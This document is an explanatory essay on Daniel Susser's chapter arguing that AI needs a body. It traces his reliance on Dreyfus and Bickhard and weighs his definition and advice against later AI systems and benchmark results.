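# Daniel Susser's "Artificial Intelligence and the Body": Dreyfus, Bickhard and what a machine would need to be intelligent

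## The paper's question and Dreyfus's case that intelligence needs a body

*Artificial Intelligence and the Body* (2013) is an eleven-page chapter in which the philosopher Daniel Susser asks what a body would be for an artificial intelligence that is not human. He starts with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who argued from the 1960s onward that intelligence depends on having a body and being at home in a world, and that the computer programs of the day lacked both. Susser accepts this, but Dreyfus describes only human bodies, so Susser turns to Mark Bickhard, a theorist of cognition who writes about physical systems in general.

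Susser wrote the chapter in the philosophy department at Stony Brook University, but he had already argued at greater length for the parallel between Dreyfus and Bickhard in a 2007 honors thesis at The George Washington University. The chapter occupies pages 277 to 287 of *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference volume edited by Vincent Müller (2012). Müller writes that the papers come from a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and that reviewers judged each one blind as a long abstract and then again as a full paper. He opens the volume with several questions, including whether to drop, supplement or defend the classical view of the mind, on which thinking is computation over representations.

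### The approach to AI that Dreyfus attacked

That classical view guided symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the field's founding in 1956 to the early 1980s. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, reconstructs the reasoning behind it. In his account, to perceive, calculate or speak is to take in information, process it and respond. A system can process only information that it holds in some internal form, and symbols are the best form for this. Like the word "dog", they don't resemble what they stand for, and a small number of them can be combined into endless messages. The system also needs rules for handling the symbols, and these rules can use only a symbol's form, because the machine doesn't understand its meaning. A digital computer applies such rules to strings of zeros and ones. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a leading AI researcher, predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do any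 task that people could.

Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and especially on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He distinguished knowing-that, the knowledge of facts one can state, from know-how, the practical skill of riding a bicycle or keeping up a conversation. Researchers in symbolic AI treated know-how as a very large amount of knowing-that. Dreyfus held instead that people can state and reason about facts only because they already know how to get around in the world.

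Dreyfus draws part of his evidence from how people acquire skills. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996) describes how learners progress from novice to expert. A novice at chess adds up the value of the pieces by rule, while a grandmaster sees the board as calling for a particular move. To test whether experts calculate, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion, add numbers at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. Dreyfus calls such practiced, unreflective activity skillful coping.

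One player in one series of games is weak evidence, and it bears only on conscious calculation. Kaplan's brain might have been following rules he did not know about. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) replies that there is no reason to believe so, since people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels do not now ride with invisible ones. This puts the burden of proof on the other side, but it does not show that the hidden rules do not exist.

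### Susser's argument, step by step

Susser does not number his premises, but they fall into this order:

1. Intelligence of any kind needs a body.
2. An artificial human intelligence would need a replica of the human body and a human upbringing.
3. Building such a thing is not feasible.
4. Human intelligence is one kind among many. Dogs, dolphins, octopuses and certain birds behave intelligently too.
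5. Researchers might therefore build an intelligence that copies neither people nor any known animal and is still useful or interesting.
6. Such an intelligence would also need a body, so its builders have to know what human, dog and octopus bodies have in common.
7. Dreyfus does not tell them, because he works from his own experience as a human being and takes the human body for granted.
8. They need a more general account of bodies, and Bickhard's theory of self-maintaining systems offers one.

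Dreyfus's idea of embodiment includes upbringing as well as anatomy. In his example, a chair invites people to sit because their bodies tire and bend at the knees, they have learned to sit, and they grew up among others who use chairs. A chair would not have invited people to sit in traditional Japan.

Susser explicitly assumes that nobody can feasibly build an artificial human. He proposes building artificial non-human intelligence instead, meaning intelligence of a different kind, which might be quite modest. This is different from "general intelligence", which in AI research means competence across a very wide range of tasks.

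Susser's argument depends mostly on its opening claim that intelligence of any kind needs a body. He takes this claim from Dreyfus, who he says has "demonstrated conclusively" that the body is fundamental to all facets of intelligent life.

### The signpost and the regress of contexts

According to Susser, Dreyfus thinks symbolic AI falsely assumes that intelligence consists in manipulating context-free symbols by formal rules, and that everything knowable about the world fits into independent representations. Brey adds that even if people do not think by rules, it might still be possible to express what they know in rules, which a program could then use to match their behavior. The example of Kaplan's chess cannot settle whether this is possible, so Dreyfus needs an argument that know-how cannot be formalized at all.

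Susser gives the argument through an example from Wittgenstein. A walker on a country road comes to a signpost with an arrow on it. She has to decide whether to go the way the arrow points or the opposite way, and whether to leave the road and carry on in a straight line if it curves. The sign's red color might matter under some local convention, and a bird flying overhead might matter to someone who knows about migration. To see that the writing on the post matters and its sturdiness does not, she has to take it as a sign and not as a place to lock a bicycle. She takes it as a sign because she is on a journey, and to grasp that she has to understand what a journey is, which requires a still wider context. If a rule has to fix each context, she needs a further context to know that the rule applies, and the series never ends.

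Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, found the same regress in an engineering proposal. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, suggested giving programs "frames", structured descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that each list the facts that normally matter. But a program has to recognize that it is at a birthday party before it can pick the right frame, and to do that it would need another frame.

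People do read signposts, so this picture must contain a mistake. Following Heidegger, Dreyfus thinks the mistake is to suppose that an intelligent creature stands outside a situation and has to work out what it means. People are normally in a situation already. The walker is on her way somewhere, and her habits and skills make the arrow stand out and leave the bird in the background before she reflects on either. She also has a stake in the outcome, since she has to act and will live with where the road takes her. This is a persuasive description of experience, but it does not explain how the relevant things come to stand out, and Dreyfus admitted in 1992 that no one knew how the brain does it.

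Susser calls this difficulty the frame problem, a name that comes from a narrower puzzle the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To describe actions in formal logic, they had to state both what each action changes and everything it leaves alone. For example, moving a block does not change its color or the color of any other block. They wanted a compact way to say that most things stay the same, and logicians have since devised several. Dreyfus and Susser mean something much broader, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with a sense of what is relevant in context. Solving the logic puzzle would not help anyone read the signpost.

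By Dreyfus's standard, giving a machine a body is not enough to solve the broad problem. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots at MIT that relied on their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. Dreyfus welcomed the advance but said that Brooks had avoided the frame problem without solving it, because the robots responded only to a small, fixed set of features and never had to learn that something new had become relevant. He made the same complaint about Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game, because the designers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game.

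### How the body settles what matters

Dreyfus names three contributions that a living body makes, and Susser adopts them all.

The structure of the brain and senses limits what a creature can perceive. People see only part of the light spectrum and hear only some wavelengths of sound, and the brain combines these inputs in fairly stable ways. As a door swings open, the outline it projects onto the eye changes, yet everyone sees a door of constant shape without having to work that out.

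The body also determines what a creature encounters, how often and in what order, which Dreyfus calls the body-dependent order of presentation. An infant encounters things it can grasp earlier and more often than things that are too large, too small or too far away. It therefore builds its understanding of the world around what it can do with its hands.

The body's last contribution is what Merleau-Ponty described as its tendency toward a maximum grip on its situation. A visitor to a gallery moves back and forth in front of a painting, without thinking about it, until both the whole and the details are clear. In a fast rally, an expert tennis player's arm goes up and the racket turns to the right angle, and she feels only a tension easing. Dreyfus insists that she need not have the finished stroke in mind. He compares her to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of film responds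 to the forces next to it, although nothing in the film represents a sphere. For Susser, this tendency supplies a standard of success, because the body registers whether an action is going well or badly. That gives the creature a reason to treat one thing as more relevant than another.

### Does the regress defeat all computation?

The regress is a problem for a program that needs a rule to tell it which rule to use. It is much less clearly a problem for a neural network, whose designers supply examples and let the strengths of its internal connections adjust until inputs produce suitable outputs. Dreyfus made this point himself, writing that a network trained on chess positions can respond to a new position as it did to an old one without first determining in what respect the two are similar. He welcomed neural networks because they gave him an answer to critics who had asked how intelligence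 could work without symbols and rules.

Yet such networks run on ordinary digital computers. Susser concludes from the regress that people must grasp contexts in some "non-formal, non-computational" way, but the argument does not establish the "non-computational" part. Müller (2013), in *20 years after the embodied mind*, distinguishes two meanings of "computation": operating on representations that already have a meaning, and operating on meaningless tokens by exact steps. The computer that runs a network follows exact steps for multiplying and adding numbers. None of those steps refers to arrows or journeys, so no regress of contexts starts. Müller lists it as a plain mistake to infer from the failure of the classical theory that cognition is not computation and that AI on computers will not work.

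Dreyfus makes a different argument about neural networks. Any two things are similar in indefinitely many ways, he argues, so a finite set of examples never determines how to generalize to new cases. He tells a story, without giving a source, of an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks hidden in a forest but failed on new photographs. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus thinks human learners avoid such mistakes because they have the same kind of body, and its senses, reach and feel for a good grip limit the generalizations they are likely to try.

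Dreyfus's argument led him to predict in 1996 that neural networks would not acquire human skills until someone put them into robots with bodies structured like ours. He called the odds against a disembodied network generalizing as people do "overwhelming". Language models trained mainly on text have since made that prediction much harder to defend.

Susser needs to show that a machine without any body would have no intelligence at all. Even if the prediction had held, the argument would show at most that a machine without a human body would lack *human* intelligence. Dreyfus grants that detecting shadows is as legitimate as detecting tanks. A machine that sorted the world in its own way would strike people as stupid because it could not join in their practices.

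In the same 1996 article, Dreyfus concedes that a disembodied being could become a chess master by playing on an imagined board. It would need only some way to perceive or imagine positions and some way to change them. He calls this an "attenuated" sense of embodiment. In that sense the claim that skill requires a body is quite plausible, but "body" then means little more than a way to perceive and act. Dreyfus's 1992 book describes a backgammon program that reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It perceived positions, acted on them and learned from the results.

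Dreyfus's remarks on success come closer to what Susser wants. A program that learns by trial and error needs a measure of how well it is doing, and its programmer has to supply it. In backgammon, the rules set the measure. Ordinary human life has no such rules, but people can feel directly, through their needs, desires and emotions, whether things are going well. Dreyfus suggests that these feelings depend on the abilities and vulnerabilities of a biological body. Here the body matters because the creature has something to lose. Dreyfus presents this as a further obstacle for AI but does not develop it into a proof.

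### Collins's objection

In *Embedded or embodied*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1996) accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in his position, one of which concerns the body. Their dispute centers on the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she acquired common sense and a rich command of language from books that others read to her.

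Guo (2026) recounts in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition* that Collins concluded that socialization, mostly through talk, makes a person intelligent, and that it requires only a minimal body, something like ears, a larynx and the parts of the brain that process language. He supported this with experiments in which color-blind people discussed color as fluently as anyone else. He also cited his own case, since he had learned the language of gravitational-wave physics, a field he had never practiced, well enough to talk with specialists undetected.

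Dreyfus replied that Madeleine is nothing like a computer. She has feelings and a body with an inside and an outside that can move around in the world. She can therefore imagine herself in the situations she hears about. In his view, people may need this bodily imagination to learn common sense, even from books.

Guo identifies a weakness in each side's argument. Collins's subjects had all grown up with bodies before they learned to talk about color or physics, so their fluency may draw on what those bodies taught them. A proper test would require raising an infant from birth on speech alone, with no other sensation, which would not be permitted. Dreyfus defends his thesis by weakening it. In arguing about networks, he stressed reaching, moving forward and getting a good grip on things. Madeleine could do little of this, and if her body suffices, those capacities matter less than he had claimed.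 Susser cites Dreyfus's published reply to Collins to support the view that an artificial human would need a human upbringing, but he does not address the objection that the upbringing might explain most of its intelligence.

### Whether Dreyfus "demonstrated conclusively"

Dreyfus himself claimed less. In the introduction to his 1992 book, he says that the failure of symbolic AI does not prove it impossible, since "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof." He also conceded, in an exchange with the philosopher Bernard Williams in the *New York Review of Books*, that a list of AI's failures proves nothing about what machines can never do. In the book he argues that programmers must either spell out everything people understand by being human or build a learning device enough like people to generalize as people do, and he calls both improbable. He also allows that engineers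 could in principle duplicate the brain's mechanisms in hardware, at least for restricted domains.

In 1967 Dreyfus published an article on why computers must have bodies. The AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) responded with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which ridiculed the article as a collection of fallacies. One of Dreyfus's early predictions has since proved wrong. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he judged further progress unlikely on a machine that would type from dictation, because listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. He was right about listeners, but dictation software now handles this difficulty without a body.

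Müller, in work published the same year as Susser's chapter, argues that the case for embodiment led its opponents to change their positions but did not refute them. Some defenders of the classical view now apply its picture of sensing, planning and acting only to conscious decisions. Others still hold that computation suffices for cognition but give up the idea that it works on meaningful representations, or they try to give a computer's symbols meaning by letting a robot interact with the world. Müller also separates three claims that are often made together. He accepts that body and cognition are intertwined in humans and animals, and that good use of a robot's body often makes for better engineering. He considers the third claim, that cognition *must* have a body, "likely false", unless it turns out that symbols have to get their meaning from contact with the world. Susser needs this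 third claim, and evidence for the other two does not establish it.

Dreyfus's question about relevance is still open. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, uses it to challenge the theory that all cognition consists in minimizing prediction errors, and doubts that the theory can explain how living creatures switch so easily from one context to another. But an unanswered question only challenges theories of mind, so "demonstrated conclusively" overstates what Dreyfus achieved. He made a strong case against programs built from explicit facts and rules, and a weaker one that human intelligence needs a human body. He offered only suggestions that intelligence in general needs a body. Susser is more careful in his abstract than in his opening sentence. There he addresses "those who find Dreyfus's critique of AI compelling" and asks what follows for non-human bodies if one grants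 Dreyfus's premise.

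## Bickhard's self-maintaining systems and Susser's definition of a body

Susser needs a description of bodies that fits an octopus or a machine as well as a person. In *The interactivist model* (2009), Bickhard starts from physics and asks how anything lasts.

### How a process keeps itself going

An atom needs nothing from its surroundings to last, because it stays intact until something hits it with enough energy to break it up. A flame lasts only while fuel and oxygen flow in and waste flows out, so it soon goes out in a sealed jar. The flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state that an isolated system settles into, and it ceases to exist when it reaches that state.

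Some far-from-equilibrium systems depend entirely on outside sources to keep going. Chemists, for example, study reactions that continue only while pumps supply the vat with fresh chemicals. Bickhard calls a candle flame self-maintaining because it helps maintain the conditions it needs to burn. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapor and burns. The heat also makes the air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries off waste.

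The flame, however, can only burn, and has no other activity to switch to when the wax runs low. A bacterium swims while it is heading toward more sugar, but when it detects that it is heading toward less, it switches to tumbling before swimming on. It switches because swimming helps keep it alive only when it is heading toward more sugar. Bickhard calls this ability recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its own self-maintenance as conditions change. In *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard illustrates what the flame lacks by imagining a science-fiction flame that seeks out a new candle when the old one runs low.

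### Error for the system itself

The bacterium does not know that it is in a sugar gradient, so something simpler must guide it. In Susser's account of Bickhard's answer, one part of the bacterium reacts to sugar by entering a particular state. Only some environments would produce that state, so it "implicitly defines" a class of environments. Another part, which controls movement, responds to the state by swimming or tumbling. This response presupposes that the environment is of the right kind, which Bickhard calls functional presupposition. Susser compares the sugar detector to a thermometer, in which mercury at the 73-degree mark implies that the temperature is 73 degrees and not 43.

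The comparison with a thermometer is helpful but can mislead, because people mark the thermometer and read it. For Bickhard, the bacterium's inner state has no such label. It sorts environments into types without describing any of them. He gives the example of physicists who count neutrinos in a mine to learn about fusion in the sun. They can learn about the sun from the count only because they already know how the two are connected. The bacterium has no such knowledge, so detecting something does not yet amount to representing it.

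In Bickhard's view, representation begins with action. Swimming helps the bacterium only in some environments, so by swimming it presupposes that it is in one of them, and that presupposition can be false. Bickhard points out that the bacterium will also swim up a saccharin gradient, which does not help it maintain itself. This is an error for the bacterium itself, not just for an observer, because its existence depends on getting food.

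The bacterium cannot detect this error, but a frog can detect some of its own. When it flicks its tongue at a fly, it is prepared for a certain internal result, and if that result does not come, it can register the failure and do something else. Bickhard thinks this answers an old skeptical argument that nobody can check their own beliefs, because they would have to step outside themselves to compare those beliefs with the world. The frog only has to compare the internal result it was prepared for with the one it got. Bickhard argues that no creature could learn from its mistakes unless it could detect some of them in this way.

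### Functions without ancestors

Bickhard needs a standard for success and error, and he takes it from thermodynamics. Unlike an atom, a far-from-equilibrium system needs upkeep to stay in existence, and whatever helps maintain it serves a function for that system. A heart's pumping serves a function for the animal, while the sound it makes does not. Parts of a parasite may serve a function for the parasite but harm its host.

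The dominant theory explains functions by evolutionary history. On this theory, kidneys have the function of filtering blood because natural selection favored earlier kidneys for doing so. Bickhard objects with a thought experiment from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a lion suddenly comes into existence, identical in every molecule to a lion in the zoo. Its kidneys filter blood just as well, but it has no ancestors, so by the historical theory its organs have no functions. Since the two lions would behave identically, having a function would make no difference to anything that happens. Bickhard adds that an organ has to be useful before selection can favor it, so the theory assumes the usefulness it ought to explain.

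The historical theory does have one clear advantage. It explains how a diseased kidney can still have a function it fails to perform. Bickhard answers that the rest of the animal works properly only if something filters the blood. The other organs' functioning therefore presupposes that the kidney will do so, and this gives the kidney its function even when it fails. He admits that it is hard to say when a damaged kidney stops being a kidney, but he thinks the historical theory has the same difficulty.

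This dispute matters for AI because machines have no evolutionary ancestors. On Bickhard's account, the organs of an animal made in a laboratory would have functions from the start. A newly built machine could likewise have needs of its own if it were the right kind of system.

### Susser's two moves

Susser first identifies recursive self-maintenance with Dreyfus's skillful coping. In his view, a system that can tell healthy surroundings from toxic ones and tends toward the healthy ones is already coping skillfully in the simplest way. He then proposes defining a body as this kind of system, or more fully, as an open thermodynamic system that can help maintain the conditions of its own existence by interacting skillfully with its environment.

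This leads him from the claim that intelligence requires a body to the stronger claim that bodies "are intelligent", with "body" referring to a thing's physical properties and "intelligent" to the same thing's capacities. Every living thing, even a bacterium, then has at least a little intelligence. Susser notes that others have defined life in similar terms, and he expects truly intelligent machines to be hard to tell from living things. Some AI researchers still pursue this idea. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) calls for artificial agents that maintain themselves, partly so that people can trust them on the basis of a shared vulnerability.

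Dreyfus's complaint about Brooks's robots is also a problem for the first move, because it applies equally to the bacterium in Bickhard's example. The bacterium responds to sugar, but evolution settled long ago that sugar matters. Unlike the robots, the bacterium has a stake in what happens, which gives it a reason to tell relevant things from irrelevant ones. But the frame problem is about the ability to do this in a new situation, and having a stake does not provide that ability.

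### Testing the definition

To count as a body, a system must need upkeep to go on existing, and it must be able to detect changes and switch its activity to secure that upkeep. The flame meets only the first condition, so it is not a body, while the bacterium meets both. Susser does not discuss thermostats, robot vacuums or language models, so the verdicts on them below apply his definition but are not his own.

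A thermostat has the same two-part arrangement as the bacterium, detecting and switching. In a simple model, a metal strip bends with the temperature and turns the heating on or off. But the thermostat's existence does not depend on the room being warm. It would still be a thermostat after years in a drawer, so it fails the first test.

The result changes if the system is the warmth of a house in winter. This warmth is far from equilibrium with the cold outside and disappears when the heating stops, and the heating system detects a drop in temperature and responds. It seems odd to call this warmth a body, but Bickhard treats a flame as a system distinct from its candle and accepts that processes often have no clear boundaries. Susser gives no rule for deciding which process to test.

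A robot vacuum is a closer case. When its battery runs low, it stops cleaning and drives to its charger, much as Bickhard's imaginary flame would go looking for a candle. But in an interview about thinking machines, *Dr. Mark Bickhard* (Faggella, 2015), Bickhard said that robots as people now conceive them are not far from equilibrium. They start with a charged battery and move closer to equilibrium as it runs down, and their parts are as stable as a rock. A vacuum can sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and still work once it is recharged.

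The vacuum is therefore not a body if the system is the physical machine. If the system is the machine's running activity, the answer is less clear, because the activity stops without power and the vacuum acts to prevent this. Some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive, so the fact that the vacuum can be switched off and on again does not rule it out as a body. Only the trip to the charger would count toward its being a body, since the cleaning serves its owner. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, similarly complains that AI research in general measures intelligence by tasks that are irrelevant to the agent itself.

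A language model on a server is a file of numbers that lasts as long as the disk does. Running it takes a constant supply of electricity, but people provide this, just as pumps feed the chemical vat. If the model's answers earn the money that pays for the power, they serve a function for the running process in Bickhard's sense. But an ordinary chatbot does not detect a threat to its power supply and change its behavior in response. It therefore has no body, and by Susser's stronger thesis it has no intelligence either, however well it performs. A program that tracked its own running costs and found paid work to cover them would come much closer to having a body, even with no change in its physical form.

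### Whether Bickhard would agree

In the 1990s Bickhard wrote about machines with some optimism. Any embodied agent, natural or artificial, has to select its next action. In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, Bickhard argues that the obvious solution to this problem is already a form of representation. In *Robots and Representations*, he says that the design of complex interactive robots "inherently yields" representation.

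In *Is Cognition an Autonomous Subsystem?*, Bickhard says that a program can detect its own errors using ordinary programming tools. It can store pointers (references) to a routine it could run next and to the internal results the routine should produce. If it runs the routine and gets a different result, it has detected an error. The machine doesn't need to be far from equilibrium to do this.

Yet in the 2015 interview with Faggella, Bickhard said he did not think computers could ever have "normativity", meaning a real difference between success and failure for the system itself. He allowed that engineers might one day build far-from-equilibrium robots with a stake in the world. The two positions are consistent if the programming recipe explains how a machine could detect a mismatch and the thermodynamics explains why the mismatch would matter to it. But a robot built by the recipe alone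 would then detect errors that do not matter to it, and it is unclear whether Bickhard should still say it has representations.

Bickhard agrees with Susser that a machine needs something to lose, but the step from "self-maintaining system" to "body" is Susser's own. Bickhard usually calls such systems autonomous and, in *Inter- and En- activism* (2016), complains that talk of embodiment in a related school of thought encourages people to study outward behavior and neglect the brain.

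### Autopoiesis, a rival account of living systems

That school is enactivism, which Susser recommends as close to his own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* traces the term "enaction" to a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, who held that organisms bring forth what is significant to them through their own activity. Enactivism grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela had developed with Humberto Maturana. In that theory, a living system is a network of components that continuously produces those same components.

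Bickhard agrees with the enactivists that life and cognition belong together, but he thinks autopoiesis is the wrong foundation. Autopoiesis is defined only by what happens inside the organism, whereas cognition is a relation between the organism and its environment. The definition also leaves no room for learning or adaptation, because a system either produces itself or does not. Later enactivists added "adaptivity", an organism's ability to regulate itself according to what it can survive, but Bickhard considers this an ad hoc repair.

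The disagreement is smaller than Bickhard makes it sound. He quotes the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who wrote in 2005 that autopoietic systems should be understood as far from equilibrium and open to exchanges of energy and matter. Bickhard replies that the definitions of autopoiesis still do not include this.

The choice of theory makes a large practical difference to someone building a machine, though. Bickhard says that self-maintenance has nothing directly to do with producing components, so a robot with factory-made parts could qualify if it kept itself going in the right way. Under autopoiesis, the robot would have to make its own parts. Susser recommends both theories without mentioning this difference.

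### Dreyfus and Bickhard on representation

Susser's two main sources appear to conflict. Dreyfus rejects representationalism, the view that mental representations are the basic units of cognition, while Bickhard spends much of his work explaining representation. Susser thinks the conflict is superficial. Dreyfus denies only that representations are fundamental, not that they exist. Bickhard agrees, since he explains how more basic processes produce them, and Susser suggests that these processes are what Dreyfus calls skills.

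Susser is right about what Dreyfus and Bickhard reject. Bickhard attacks what he calls encodingism, the assumption that all representations work like Morse code. Three dots mean the letter "s" only to people who already know the letter, so the code gets its meaning from something else. If every representation got its meaning from another in this way, none would mean anything. The argument closely resembles Dreyfus's regress of contexts.

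Bickhard and Dreyfus still disagree about where representation begins. For Bickhard, a creature represents its surroundings in a primitive way when it acts on an anticipation that could prove false, so a tennis player's stroke would involve representation. Dreyfus compares the tennis player to a soap bubble, in which nothing represents the final shape. Part of this disagreement may be about words, since Dreyfus also speaks of what a skilled agent "has learned to expect". Susser's definition of a body doesn't depend on who is right, because it relies on self-maintenance. But the disagreement casts some doubt on his claim that Bickhard describes Dreyfus's skillful coping in more general terms.

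### Is the claim true only by definition?

According to Susser, Dreyfus and Bickhard both take intelligence to be, more or less, acting skillfully to satisfy one's needs and interests. He then defines a body as a system that maintains itself by interacting skillfully with its environment. Given these definitions, it is unsurprising that intelligence needs a body and that bodies are intelligent, because both definitions include skill and only something that needs upkeep has needs. Someone who calls a chess program intelligent is using the word differently, and these definitions are no reason for them to stop using it that way.

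Other researchers have found the same difficulty with embodiment. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, write that the thesis of embodiment remains unclear because it depends on what people mean by "body" and "cognition". Ziemke, in *Are Robots Embodied?*, identifies five notions of embodiment, including mere coupling between agent and environment, having a physical body and having a body like an organism's. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, observes that nobody seems able to define embodiment in a way that excludes trivial cases. Susser's definition excludes them better than most, since it rules out rocks, flames and thermostats, but the warmth of a heated house remains a problem.

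A definition can also be a discovery. Identifying water with H2O was one, because the formula explained how water behaves. Susser's definition would be a similar discovery if self-maintenance explained why intelligent creatures can learn, generalize and cope with new situations. He does not try to show that it does, and says he is "unable here to argue more fully and persuasively" for his view.

### From the bacterium to the person

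Susser credits Bickhard with showing how higher intelligence might plausibly arise from such simple beginnings, and Bickhard does offer a sketch of how. A frog that sees two flies and a worm has several actions open to it. In more complex creatures, one action can make others possible, as when opening the refrigerator lets a person get a drink, and these possibilities form a web. For a small child, a toy block is a stable cluster in this web. Each way of looking at or handling the block leads to the others, and the cluster survives when the child drops the block or puts it in the toy box, though not when someone burns it. To explain abstract ideas, Bickhard adds a second system that interacts with the first as the first interacts with the world. If the first system tries everything three times before giving up, the second can pick out the number three.

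Bickhard presents this only as a viable candidate for a theory of representation. It also gives Susser less support than it seems to, because self-maintenance plays no visible part in the later steps. Bickhard described the toy block in much the same way in the 1990s, using the kind of anticipations he said pointers and routines could supply. If a program could build a web of such anticipations without needing anything for itself, higher intelligence might not have to start from a body in Susser's sense.

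Susser's general definition also leaves out much of what Dreyfus said about people. Dreyfus's visitor to a gallery steps back from a painting until she sees it well, but the better view does not help keep her alive. She feels drawn to sit in a chair partly because she grew up among people who use chairs. A hunger striker may succeed by her own standards while failing at self-maintenance. Because his project is about non-human intelligence, Susser can fairly reply that he is defining only what all bodies have in common, and that human culture adds further standards. But he also hopes for machines that are "usefully or interestingly intelligent", and recursive self-maintenance does not explain how a machine would come to care about anything beyond its own upkeep.

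## The paper's advice to AI researchers and what AI has done since

Susser ends his chapter with three pieces of advice for people who build AI. All of them follow from his definition of a body as a self-maintaining system.

### What Susser recommends

Susser first advises researchers to develop a machine's intelligence and its body together. If bodies are intelligent, as he claims, nobody can build the intelligence on its own and add a body later. He thinks many researchers who took Dreyfus seriously missed this. His examples are Cog, a humanoid robot project of Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who modeled the dynamics of the brain on computers. Susser argues that the Cog team attached a robot body to a complex computer, while Freeman tried to capture embodiment in a digital model, and that both treated the body as something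 intelligence requires rather than as what intelligence is. He concludes that hardware and software "cannot be understood as fundamentally distinct", and that designers should organize the physical machine itself around coping with its environment.

Susser is stricter here than Dreyfus, whose 2007 article treated Freeman's model as a promising account of how an animal's brain picks out what matters to it. Susser points to a chapter by Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop in the same volume for work closer to his own idea. It discusses animats, which here are robots controlled by living nerve cells grown in a dish.

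He also advises researchers to start with physical systems that have only a few skills but can adapt and learn, and to let complexity emerge from there. Besides enactivism, he sees promise in genetic programming, in which a computer varies programs at random and keeps the ones that work best. He also recommends "generative AI", a phrase he takes from a 2010 book by Tijn van der Zant. Susser used it for a way of growing complex intelligence out of simple systems, though it now means systems that produce text or images.

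Finally, Susser advises researchers to ask why creatures are intelligent as well as how. A bacterium that could not tell more sugar from less would starve. Susser thinks a machine will understand its world only if it, too, needs intelligence to function, and he calls this a "constitutive need". A chess program has no such need, since it runs just as well when it plays badly. Susser thinks the body produces this need and so makes the world matter to the creature.

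### What large trained networks can do

AI advanced by a different route. Companies trained very large neural networks, mainly on text and images, and ran them in data centers. An engineer can copy a finished network from one set of machines to another without changing what it does, so hardware and software remain separate. The networks do not maintain themselves in Bickhard's sense either.

These systems now do difficult intellectual work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Most extend a known result with known techniques, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it solved 46. The team ran each system only once, so small differences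 between scores mean little. The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions.

Most work is less tidy than physics problems with a single correct answer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's November 2026 product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index leaves out physical labor and projects that require dealing with other people, and the best model still fails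 on most of the projects it includes. But the top score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months without anyone giving the models a body.

### Which of Susser's claims this counts against

Susser's advice has proved a poor guide to building capable machines. Language models are useful and resemble no known animal, as he hoped, yet their makers followed almost none of his advice. These developers built systems that learn, as he wanted, but they began with enormous networks instead of small physical systems and gave those networks no need to be intelligent.

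Susser was recommending a direction for research, not predicting what would succeed, and his approach may yet produce something better. But he did write that researchers *must* design physical systems for coping with their environments if they want "truly intelligent" ones. To defend that claim now, he would have to say that a system can do a physicist's calculations and a designer's projects without being truly intelligent. This is consistent with his definitions, but it means engineers can learn very little from them about what a machine without a body will be unable to do.

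Part of the case for bodies survives, because language models learned from text that people with bodies wrote. Their success therefore does not show that intelligence could have arisen in a world without bodies. But this supports Collins, who stressed learning through talk, more than Susser, who argues that each intelligent system needs its own body.

The physics problems also bear on relevance, which is central to Dreyfus's argument. One problem concerns black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime and gives very little explanation. To solve it, a physicist would normally find an earlier paper on the five-dimensional case and work out which equations to change. Chandra and colleagues report that two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra made the necessary changes. The weaker systems made the kind of mistake Dreyfus would have expected,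 but Astra avoided it without a body, so it is hard to believe that only a body could supply the sense of what matters in such a case.

A good physicist who finds a question too hard will often switch to an easier one that is just as interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current systems do this poorly, and when asked to invent problems, they dwell on details that physicists find dull. This is closer to Dreyfus's concern, because the system has no set question to guide its search. The team has not measured this weakness or claimed that it will last. Physicists also learn much of their taste from other physicists, so a lack of taste need not come from the lack of a body.

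None of these results measures whether the systems have anything at stake. Astra loses nothing when it gets a problem wrong, so a defender of Susser can accept every score and still say that the systems lack something essential.

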